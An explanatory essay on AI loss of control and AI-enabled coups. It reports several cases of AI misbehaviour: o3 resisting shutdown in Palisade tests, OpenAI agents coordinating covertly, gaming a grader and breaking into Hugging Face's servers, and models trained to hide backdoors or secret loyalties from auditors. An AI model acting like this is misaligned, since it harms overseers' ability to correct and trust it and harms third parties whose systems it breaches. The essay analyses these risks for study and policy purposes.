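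People can lose control of an AI system even if it doesn't resist them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases where people passively hand over control, which is closer to a slow loss of influence than to an escape, and cases where people deliberately release a highly independent system.

### The argument for catastrophe

The argument that an escape could end in catastrophe has four premises:

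1. The technology can persist or spread without its operators.
2. It does so against their wishes.
3. People detect it or shut it down too late.
4. The damage is global and irreversible.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of catastrophe at about 6%. The premises apply to living organisms as well as to AI, but the evidence for each premise is very different for the two.

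### Whether AI could persist without its operators

AI seems badly suited to surviving on its own. A leading model needs servers full of expensive chips, a great deal of electricity, and people to replace broken parts, and whoever pays for these can stop.

However, an escaped model would not need to own any of these things. Criminals already rent servers with stolen money and run programs on other people's computers without permission. An AI system that could do the same would still depend on human industry, but not on the people who were supposed to control it.

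In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. RepliBench divides self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying out the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. The institute gave five models 65 tasks in 20 groups, in controlled environments that simulated some outside services. It did not ask any model to carry out the whole process.

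Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. In 15 of the 20 task groups, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest version of each task, that was true in nine groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

This measure is generous because it allows ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An escaping system might also get ten attempts, but each failure could alert someone.

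In December 2025, the institute reported that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. A system with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously, and it thought such an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

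In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available AI models had copied themselves. Meta's model did so in five out of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. But the researchers had told the systems to replicate, and the model files were already accessible on the same machine. The systems didn't have to find money, pass an identity check or steal anything.

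*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the British and Chinese work along with newer experiments from 2026. It treats these results as evidence about component skills, not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. The trend makes it risky to rely on the models' incompetence for long. The need for chips and electricity is a more lasting obstacle because it limits where a large model could run undetected.

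### Why a system might act against its operators' wishes

Anyone who predicts that AI systems will act against their operators has to explain why, because these systems take instructions. The spread of a bacterium needs no such explanation, since bacteria can't take instructions and so need no motive to spread where people don't want them.

One explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals have reason to do some of the same things to achieve them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. Suppose one machine is meant to prove theorems and another to make coffee. Neither can do its job once switched off, and both could do it better with more money, electricity and computing power. Each therefore has a reason to keep running and gather resources, although nobody gave it these goals and it need not value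 either for its own sake.

A small example shows why the claim applies to so many goals. Suppose that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among ten others. If its goal ranks the 11 outcomes in random order, there is a 1 in 11 chance that being switched off ranks first. In all other cases, the machine does better by staying on.

But developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems to be useful, and can train them to stop when told. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the claim is weaker than it looks even for random goals. He found that rational agents with random desires would lean towards keeping those desires and having more choices later, but found no similar general tendency to preserve themselves or acquire resources. A system with a small task also has little reason to gather resources. If it is asked to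 make coffee, for example, seizing a data centre would take far more effort than the task itself.

These objections count against the idea that nearly any capable AI would seek power, but they don't show that training will produce the goals developers intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists several other ways a system could come to act against its operators. In "proxy gaming", it pursues a flawed measure of success to an extreme. One AI agent, trained on a boat-racing game, learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. A system's goals might also drift as it adapts to new circumstances, or it might only appear to be under control.

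Experiments on shutdown support both sides. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, the number fell to seven. Instrumental convergence predicts the first result, since the model had problems left to solve. The second suggests that a clear instruction usually outweighs this pressure, but a system that could do serious damage would need a more reliable safeguard.

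### Whether people would notice in time

AI runs on physical machines that somebody owns, and large computations use a lot of electricity and leave records. Early failures would also be clumsy, so people would probably get warnings while the systems were still weak enough to stop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control would emerge gradually, which would leave time to intervene.

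A warning helps only if somebody understands it and has the authority to act on it, and the problem may grow in the meantime. A program that doubles its number of copies every day would have 128 times as many after a week of meetings. Shutting down a system also causes more disruption as more people depend on it, so managers may want stronger evidence before they act.

Testing a system before release may not reveal the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that can tell whether they are being tested or used for real. Such a model could behave well in tests and differently after release. In February 2026, the report said that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but that there was too little evidence to tell how their capabilities and tendencies would develop.

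### Whether the damage would be global and irreversible

Only damage that is both global and permanent would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Sceptics can reasonably accept the first three premises and still doubt that the damage would be this great. An AI system that spread to thousands of servers would be a serious criminal nuisance, but to do permanent global damage it would have to overcome armies, governments and billions of people, many of whom can live without the internet. People could disconnect networks, replace equipment and use other AI systems to find and stop the escaped one.

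Those who fear a catastrophe reply that they mean much more capable systems. Such a system might invent new weapons, manipulate people into helping it, or wait to act until societies depended on it. This reply is coherent, but it rests on predictions about machines that nobody has built. Written scenarios don't make up for this lack of evidence. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate the harm, and four of those 12 ended in extinction.

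Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) take this criticism further. In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and humanlike pictures of AI. Some authors defined the dangerous kind of AI by its consciousness, and one expected AI to develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues argue that such predictions cannot be proved or disproved and distract lawmakers from present harms and from the power of large technology companies.

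The criticism of picturing AI as humanlike does not apply to instrumental convergence, which requires only that a system choose actions that serve its goal. The review is also somewhat dated, because it relies on a literature search from September 2024 and deliberately excludes work that had not passed peer review, where much of the technical research appears. Its complaint about speculation is hardest to answer for global, irreversible damage. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on evidence of how companies and institutions actually use AI. Past escapes and near-escapes provide some of this evidence.

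### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It did not destroy files. To limit its growth, Morris had the program check whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it kept a second copy running anyway. This happened often enough that copies piled up on the same machines until many were too slow to use.

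The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, though these numbers began as a guess. When Morris saw what was happening, he asked a friend to send an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The network was so disrupted that the message reached few people in time to help.

Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm's code and circulated fixes. Restarting a computer removed the worm, and the fixes kept it from coming back, so most of the network recovered within days. The worm ran on only two types of computer, so it did not infect the rest of the internet.

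The worm clearly persisted and spread without Morris's involvement. He wanted it to spread but not to bring computers to a halt, so it went against his wishes only in part. A badly chosen number caused the trouble, not a goal that conflicted with his. Morris reacted too late to stop the worm, but other people reacted in time. The excessive copying that did the damage also made the worm impossible to overlook, and one that copied itself less might have lasted much longer. The damage was neither global nor irreversible.

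The American government responded by funding a permanent computer security emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1990, a court convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who study the possibility think it would take at least another decade.

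In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life themselves, warned in the journal *Science* about the dangers of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to reversed ones. Many of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack mirror bacteria for the same reason. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment without natural enemies. They recommended that researchers not create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support such work, without strong evidence that the organisms would be safe.

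Critics doubted that mirror bacteria would thrive outside a laboratory, because much of the food there would have the wrong handedness for them. The scientists who had warned about the bacteria replied that some nutrients have no handedness and might be enough. No experiment can settle the question safely, because it would require creating the bacteria.

Other critics worried more that restrictions aimed at a distant danger could discourage research on mirror-image molecules, which might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. To avoid this, the warning had distinguished single molecules, which cannot reproduce, from whole organisms, which can. It is harder to decide which of the steps in between to restrict, and scientists discussed where to draw the line at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

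In the same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither this recommendation nor the scientists' own is legally binding, so both rely on the cooperation of a fairly small number of laboratories and funders.

A mirror bacterium would be a stronger candidate for a runaway than gray goo, because bacteria can already move, feed and reproduce without help. If the warning is right, it could persist without its makers, and it would not follow anyone's wishes. Doctors might also recognise the first infections too late, and nobody could recall the organism once it had settled in soil and water around the world. All four premises might hold, but none has been tested, and the first would be false if a mirror bacterium couldn't find enough food. The proposed ban would protect people even if that doubt remained, because the organism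 could not escape if nobody created it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps on a computer. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The main accounts of what happened next are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

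On 8 July, an agent with a task it couldn't solve left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

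Impossible tasks were a major cause of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned in their messages were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to work out the expected answers without doing the tasks, but their messages show they expected a grader to check how they had got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

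A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but an agent can act against its operators' wishes without malice. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent messaged it "GO". Others refused to take part, but METR estimates that over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined the attack.

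The incident partly supports instrumental convergence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords, information and access that might be useful to the group. But they did not consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, often because they had little time left or thought they had already failed. Another agent cancelled a similar experiment because running it might have ruined the agent's own task.

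OpenAI had been slow to recognise the danger. Its agents had left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, during an earlier training run. An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know what the messages meant. Their repair incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

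The attack on Hugging Face ended in two steps. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. Agents continued to break into OpenAI's own research network until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the tests. The next day, OpenAI linked the tests to the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

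The agents clearly acted against their operators' wishes and were detected too late to prevent the break-in. They were only partly persistent. Messages let later agents continue the work of earlier ones, but the model directing the attack was running on OpenAI's computers, and each agent stopped when its run ended. The damage was not global, and both companies regained control. The incident therefore fits the European definition of lost control far better than the one in the International AI Safety Report. The scale proposed by Stix and colleagues would class it as a deviation unless it cost $1.4 billion or more.

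OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and argues it had left out protections it already used elsewhere. In later experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. The company also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, but they suggest ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm.

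METR's investigators were more independent because they took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days at the company and could not run the main model. They relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long records, and warn that it may have made mistakes they did not catch. They note that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. OpenAI has since changed its rules for the most severe alerts, so staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

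## How a small group could seize power

The most familiar way to seize power is a coup. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its chief executive. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts in 94 countries. Of these attempts, 227 succeeded and only 12 took place in Europe.

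In a self-coup, a sitting leader removes the checks on their own power, for example by dissolving the legislature or ignoring the courts. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, including only rapid, illegal moves. Other leaders weaken courts and legislatures gradually, and many of their steps are legal. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, and by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, but the change has no clear date. The dataset in *Incumbent takeovers* covers power grabs by sitting leaders more broadly and lists 495 between 1918 and 2019.

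Concentration of power is a broader term than seizure of power and need not involve wrongdoing. A party that wins a landslide and a company that outsells its rivals both gain power. Their position may make a later seizure easier, but they have not seized power as long as voters, courts and competitors can still take it away.

Breaking the law is a good but imperfect sign that a seizure of power is illegitimate, because a leader who controls the legislature can change the law first. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, suggests asking whether someone gained power by a fair process, whether elections, courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The answers can conflict. For example, the officers who overthrew Mauritania's government in 2005 acted illegally, but elections followed in which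 they barred members of the military from standing.

### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

A ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers to guard ministries, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. A seizure of power can fail if enough of them refuse.

In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Senior civil servants refused to work for him, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament building. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. The soldiers did not, and the legislators voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration.

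Soldiers matter most in the first hours of a seizure, and officials and workers matter more in the months that follow. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, the researcher mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country. A ruler whose machines did the work of soldiers, officials and workers would not have to fear that people would refuse to do it, which is why Drexler thought that states might one day discard their people.

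### Why officers join the side they expect to win

Refusal is hard because each person has to guess what everyone else will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), bases his account of coups on this problem. He assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coup attempts in Ghana.

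Singh argues that officers in a coup support whichever side they expect other officers to support, because they want to avoid a civil war and don't want to end up on the losing side. Game theorists call such a situation a coordination game. As a result, the stronger or more popular side does not necessarily win.

Suppose ten commanders all prefer the elected government to a rebel general, but each cares even more about not standing alone. If each expects the others to obey the government, all ten obey it. But if each believes the others have joined the rebel, all ten may join him, although none of them wanted him to win. In both cases, no commander gains by switching sides alone. A rebel who controls a tenth of an army can sometimes defeat the rest because the other commanders do not know that they all prefer the government.

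Senior officers succeed in coups more often than junior ones, and Singh thinks this is because they can more easily make victory look certain. Writing for Good Authority, he reports that coups were no less likely to succeed in democracies or in countries with high economic growth, where he assumes governments were fairly popular. The plotters he interviewed had given little thought to how the public would react, and most attempts ended before civilians could organise.

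The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how the stronger side can lose because of what people expect to happen. Senior officials detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and declared a state of emergency. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, climbed onto a tank outside the parliament in Moscow and called on people to resist. The plotters had far more force, but according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review of Singh's book, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. Much of this was untrue. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off an attack on the parliament, and lost power after three days. They would not have had that doubt if their troops had been certain to obey.

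Sutton (2016), in another review of *Seizing Power*, points out that Singh's statistical case for coordination rests on only two patterns, the success of senior officers and the tendency of successful coups to follow earlier successes. Generals also command more troops than captains, so their success would fit equally well with the view that the stronger side wins.

Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that beliefs and civilians have mattered more elsewhere. When junior officers revolted in Tokyo in 1936, some generals sympathised with them until the emperor, whose authority they considered divine, ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters announced their victory on television, but President Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Singh's account works best for short military coups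 in which nobody can easily find out what others think, and explains less about self-coups, which may take years.

### What AI would have to be able to do

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask what would happen to these checks if AI could replace the people who provide them. They use "coup" more loosely than Powell and Thyne do, to include self-coups and seizures of power by the head of an AI company, who holds no position in the state.

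The April 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups" assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and hacking. This AI could also control robots that replace soldiers and manual workers. The report stresses that this is far beyond the AI available at the time.

The number of AI copies a group can run matters as well as how skilled they are. One projection is that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power equal to 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 2 × 10^15 calculations a second, so at 40% use they would together perform about 10^23. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations a second. If AI needed as many calculations as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and 10 billion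 copies, all working day and night.

Nobody knows whether AI will become that efficient, but the argument would hold even with a much lower figure, because a large ministry employs thousands of people, not billions. The assumption that AI will be better than experts at politics is less certain. In the interview, Davidson says AI has done surprisingly well in studies of persuasion. He expects strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. A plan for winning a power struggle may take years to test, and nobody can rerun history to see whether another plan would have worked better.

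### The three risk factors

One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader, which Davidson and colleagues call "singular loyalty". A head of state, who is often the formal commander of the armed forces, could seek this loyalty openly by arguing that military AI should simply follow the commander's orders. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it, since its framers did not have a robot army in mind.

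A better rule would be hard to write because laws, orders and moral norms sometimes conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. A war or another emergency would also leave less time to settle these questions before the machines went into service.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the public or its owner while working for someone else. The authors worry most about the heads of AI companies. In 2025, building such a loyalty into a leading model would have taken much technical work, and other employees would probably have noticed. If AI did the research, a chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Years later, the company might sell the military a system whose hidden loyalty dated from before the military was involved.

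The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. The number of leading developers could shrink as training costs rise, or if a government merged their projects. A company that automated AI research first might also pull far ahead of the others. Within a company, managers may keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary employees while senior executives exempt themselves from the restrictions. Automation would narrow access further by replacing the human researchers who now need to use the best models.

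These dangers reinforce one another. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could hide an AI's loyalty from auditors who had only weaker tools. A secretly loyal AI could do badly on tests to conceal its abilities, or give the leader's opponents bad advice.

### Routes to power

The paper describes four ways to seize power with military AI, as well as older methods that AI could make easier. The table lists who might attempt each and what they would need.

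| Route | Who could attempt it | What it depends on | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | Head of state or senior officer | The military gives one person command of many autonomous weapons | Several people share command |
| Military AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | Most likely the head of an AI company | Nobody finds the loyalty before deployment | Audits and several independent suppliers |
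| Hackers take over military AI | Officials or executives with exclusive access to the best hacking tools | Many weapons share the same weaknesses | Defenders get the best tools first |
| A group secretly builds its own force | Company head, head of state or senior officer | AI and robots can make weapons without human staff | Governments oversee weapons research and factories |
| AI assists a conventional coup or self-coup | Military officers or head of state | One side has much better AI, or AI replaces officials who might object | Wide access to AI and a ban on partisan use by governments |

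Only the secret build-up and the conventional routes could work without autonomous weapons already in military use. The other routes would need such weapons, but not a fully automated army. Davidson says that 10% of the military machines could be enough if they were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This applies Singh's coordination argument to machines, except that the plotter would not have to deceive the other forces, because they would already be designed to stand aside.

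The conventional routes require the least new technology. A head of state with cheap AI labour could use legal powers that governments now lack the staff to use, such as close surveillance or prosecuting opponents for minor offences. Replacing election commission staff with obedient AI would remove people who might refuse to falsify a result. If taxes on AI companies paid for most of the budget, the government would also depend less on its citizens' prosperity. This has been compared to the "resource curse", in which rulers whose revenue comes from oil or minerals become less accountable to taxpayers.

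### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules before AI can give serious help with a coup. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or give an AI a hidden loyalty. Different officers would control different military machines, or large groups of machines would need orders from several people, possibly with a court able to veto illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Dealing with any uprising would then fall to human soldiers, who could refuse.

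Written rules would not restrain a chief executive who could order staff to ignore them. Under the proposed safeguards, separate teams would therefore control different stages of AI development, several people would review all the code, and companies would keep digital fingerprints of finished models so that others could detect tampering. Outside auditors would examine each model's inner workings and training data for hidden loyalties. Autonomous weapons would have an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation.

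The authors also want more people to have access to powerful AI, so that no single group can outmatch everyone else. This conflicts with the need to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and hostile states, so they would set different rules for different capabilities. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, the people who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first, and the public would get AI that gives strategic advice wherever possible. The authors oppose merging AI companies into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other dangers, because a merger would leave nobody else with the expertise to check the project's work. They accept that it could also improve security and reduce pressure to rush.

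A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards. The authors reply that other parties would have to agree to some of the changes, such as new contract terms, and that removing a cheap, well-established safeguard would be hard to justify. They also expect many leaders to be opportunists who would seize power if it were easy but would not spend years preparing. Against a determined leader with a loyal party, the safeguards would mainly delay the attempt and make it more visible.

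### Whether governments would arm AI

Generals have their own reasons not to hand weapons to a machine that might malfunction, attack its own side or be hacked. American military policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, although it does not ban autonomous weapons. Robot armies that can replace soldiers are still a prediction.

Davidson and colleagues reply that military competition could overcome this caution. If AI systems doing research made weapons improve much faster, a country that kept humans involved in every decision might expect to lose a war. The risk of a coup at home would seem speculative by comparison.

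A dispute in early 2026 gives some evidence about who will set limits on the government's use of AI. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current AI is too unreliable to control such weapons. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

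In this dispute, the government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could punish the company and turn to a competitor, so a contractual limit on a government is weak unless most suppliers insist on it. The dispute does not show that anyone intended a coup, and the department denied wanting the models for either of the two excluded uses.

Another objection to relying on companies is that voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but not a chief executive who decides which weapons the army may have. The report favors legislation and oversight by several branches of government, which would not leave the decision to either a president or a company.

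### Rivals with AI of their own

On one view, better AI helps both sides of a power struggle and doesn't necessarily favour the plotter. If a president used AI to outmanoeuvre the legislature, the legislature could use AI too. AI companies compete closely, courts and journalists would have capable AI assistants, and foreign governments would be watching.

How much a small group gains from having better AI than its opponents depends on the size of its lead. Opponents whose AI is a few weeks behind may do nearly as well, but if AI progress sped up sharply, a lag of several months could put them at a large disadvantage. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them.

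Anthropic created a gap in access to advanced AI in April 2026, when it decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses for general release. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before others acquired similar tools.

This shows that a private company can hold a capability of national importance and decide by its own criteria who gets it. Whether a small group can keep such a lead is less clear, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only three months later, so Anthropic was not the only company with models capable of serious attacks. Sharing the model with defenders resembles what Davidson and colleagues recommend, although they would want public authorities to help choose the defenders.

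Taking over a country by hacking would require both an AI model that is strong at hacking and an army full of autonomous weapons with shared weaknesses. No country has such an army. Until one does, a group with the model could disrupt communications or damage infrastructure during a crisis, but soldiers would still have to decide whose orders to follow.

### AI that refuses to help

AI might also refuse to help seize power, as soldiers and officials have. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. It absolutely forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

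A model that reliably followed these rules would restore part of the old check on power, and could do so in every copy at once. But the rules describe what developers want, which may differ from what the models do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so despite their own written objections. Public models run with more protections, so they may act against their own objections less often.

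The rules also leave gaps. The constitution does not fully apply to some specialised models that Anthropic trains, and an insider with enough authority could train a version without the prohibition. A plotter could also split the work into tasks that look innocent, such as lobbying, which is legal, or finding software weaknesses, which is the first step towards repairing them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want people to review records of a model's use across many sessions, because a single request may reveal nothing.

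It is equally hard to say how a model should interpret an ambiguous law. If it follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain power over it. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it relies on its own judgment, a clever argument might lead it to accept a loophole. The authors do not choose among these options, but they recommend testing models on an enormous range of strange and controversial cases before giving them power.

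Even machines that reliably refuse to help with a coup may not prevent one. Singh's account implies that a coup can succeed when soldiers stay in their barracks, and machines that refuse to take sides would have the same effect. But machines ordered to resist an illegitimate government would have to decide which government was illegitimate, and if they were wrong, they could overthrow an elected one.

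### Whether anyone would notice

Large conspiracies tend to leak. Secretly training a model, designing weapons and building factories would involve engineers, suppliers and accountants, any of whom could alert the authorities. But according to the report, AI could do these people's jobs. Factories would still need land, electricity and materials, though, so a secret build-up of weapons would be easier to spot than a change to a model's training.

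In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed topics. xAI said that the model had tried to align itself with the company's views, and changed the model's instructions. The incident suggests that AI can defer to its owner even if nobody planned it. This behavior was easy to discover because the model displayed its searches, which a model with a deliberately hidden loyalty would avoid doing.

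In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment showed that a model can keep a hidden rule through later training, but responding to a date is much simpler than carrying out a plan to help someone take power.

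In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such a secret. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in AI training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that found it could inspect the model's inner workings and training data, while the fourth could only question the model as an ordinary customer would. This supports the demand for deep access, but the teams knew that they were looking for something, and they did not face a model more capable than themselves that was trying to mislead them.

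*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the feared case. It is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked. Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and training the models further not to confess made it harder to find. A company head who wanted to hide a loyalty could choose the method that was hardest to detect and test it against the known audits first. Auditors would have an advantage only if they had full access to the model and used tools that the company had not been able to practise against.

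## Whether one group could rule everyone and keep power

A group that seizes a country may still fail to extend its power across the world or to keep it. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 but has never ruled another country. The Mongols conquered much of Asia and eastern Europe in the thirteenth century, but their empire broke into rival parts within about 60 years of its founding.

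Warnings about a permanent world dictatorship often treat three claims as one: that a group could take over a state, that it could dominate the world, and that it could rule indefinitely. An AI-enabled coup would only give the group control of a state. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no totalitarian state has come close to dominating the world or ruling indefinitely.

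### Decisive strategic advantages and singletons

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the leading AI improved very quickly.

Such an advantage depends on what everyone else has. A modern infantry battalion might have dominated the world in the year 1000 but could not do so today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, as the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. A government that can destroy every foreign city may not be able to make foreigners obey it or to survive their retaliation.

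A decisive strategic advantage is an ability that its holder might never use. One possible result of using it is a singleton, a world with a single agency at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) specifies that this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major matters such as taxation and the division of territory.

A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic that could reliably defend itself. A singleton could also be a superintelligent machine that keeps the peace and otherwise leaves people alone. Bostrom also includes a moral code that everyone follows because its followers treat each other better than they treat outsiders. A singleton therefore need not be tyrannical, and it could prevent arms races or stop an elite from taking most of the world's wealth.

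A bad singleton would be dangerous because nobody outside it could correct it. When one country among many adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to better-run places. Bostrom observes that the subjects of a bad singleton would have none of these remedies.

He still thinks humanity will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, because people have moved from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence that they will take the last step, to a singleton. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up.

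### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world rule

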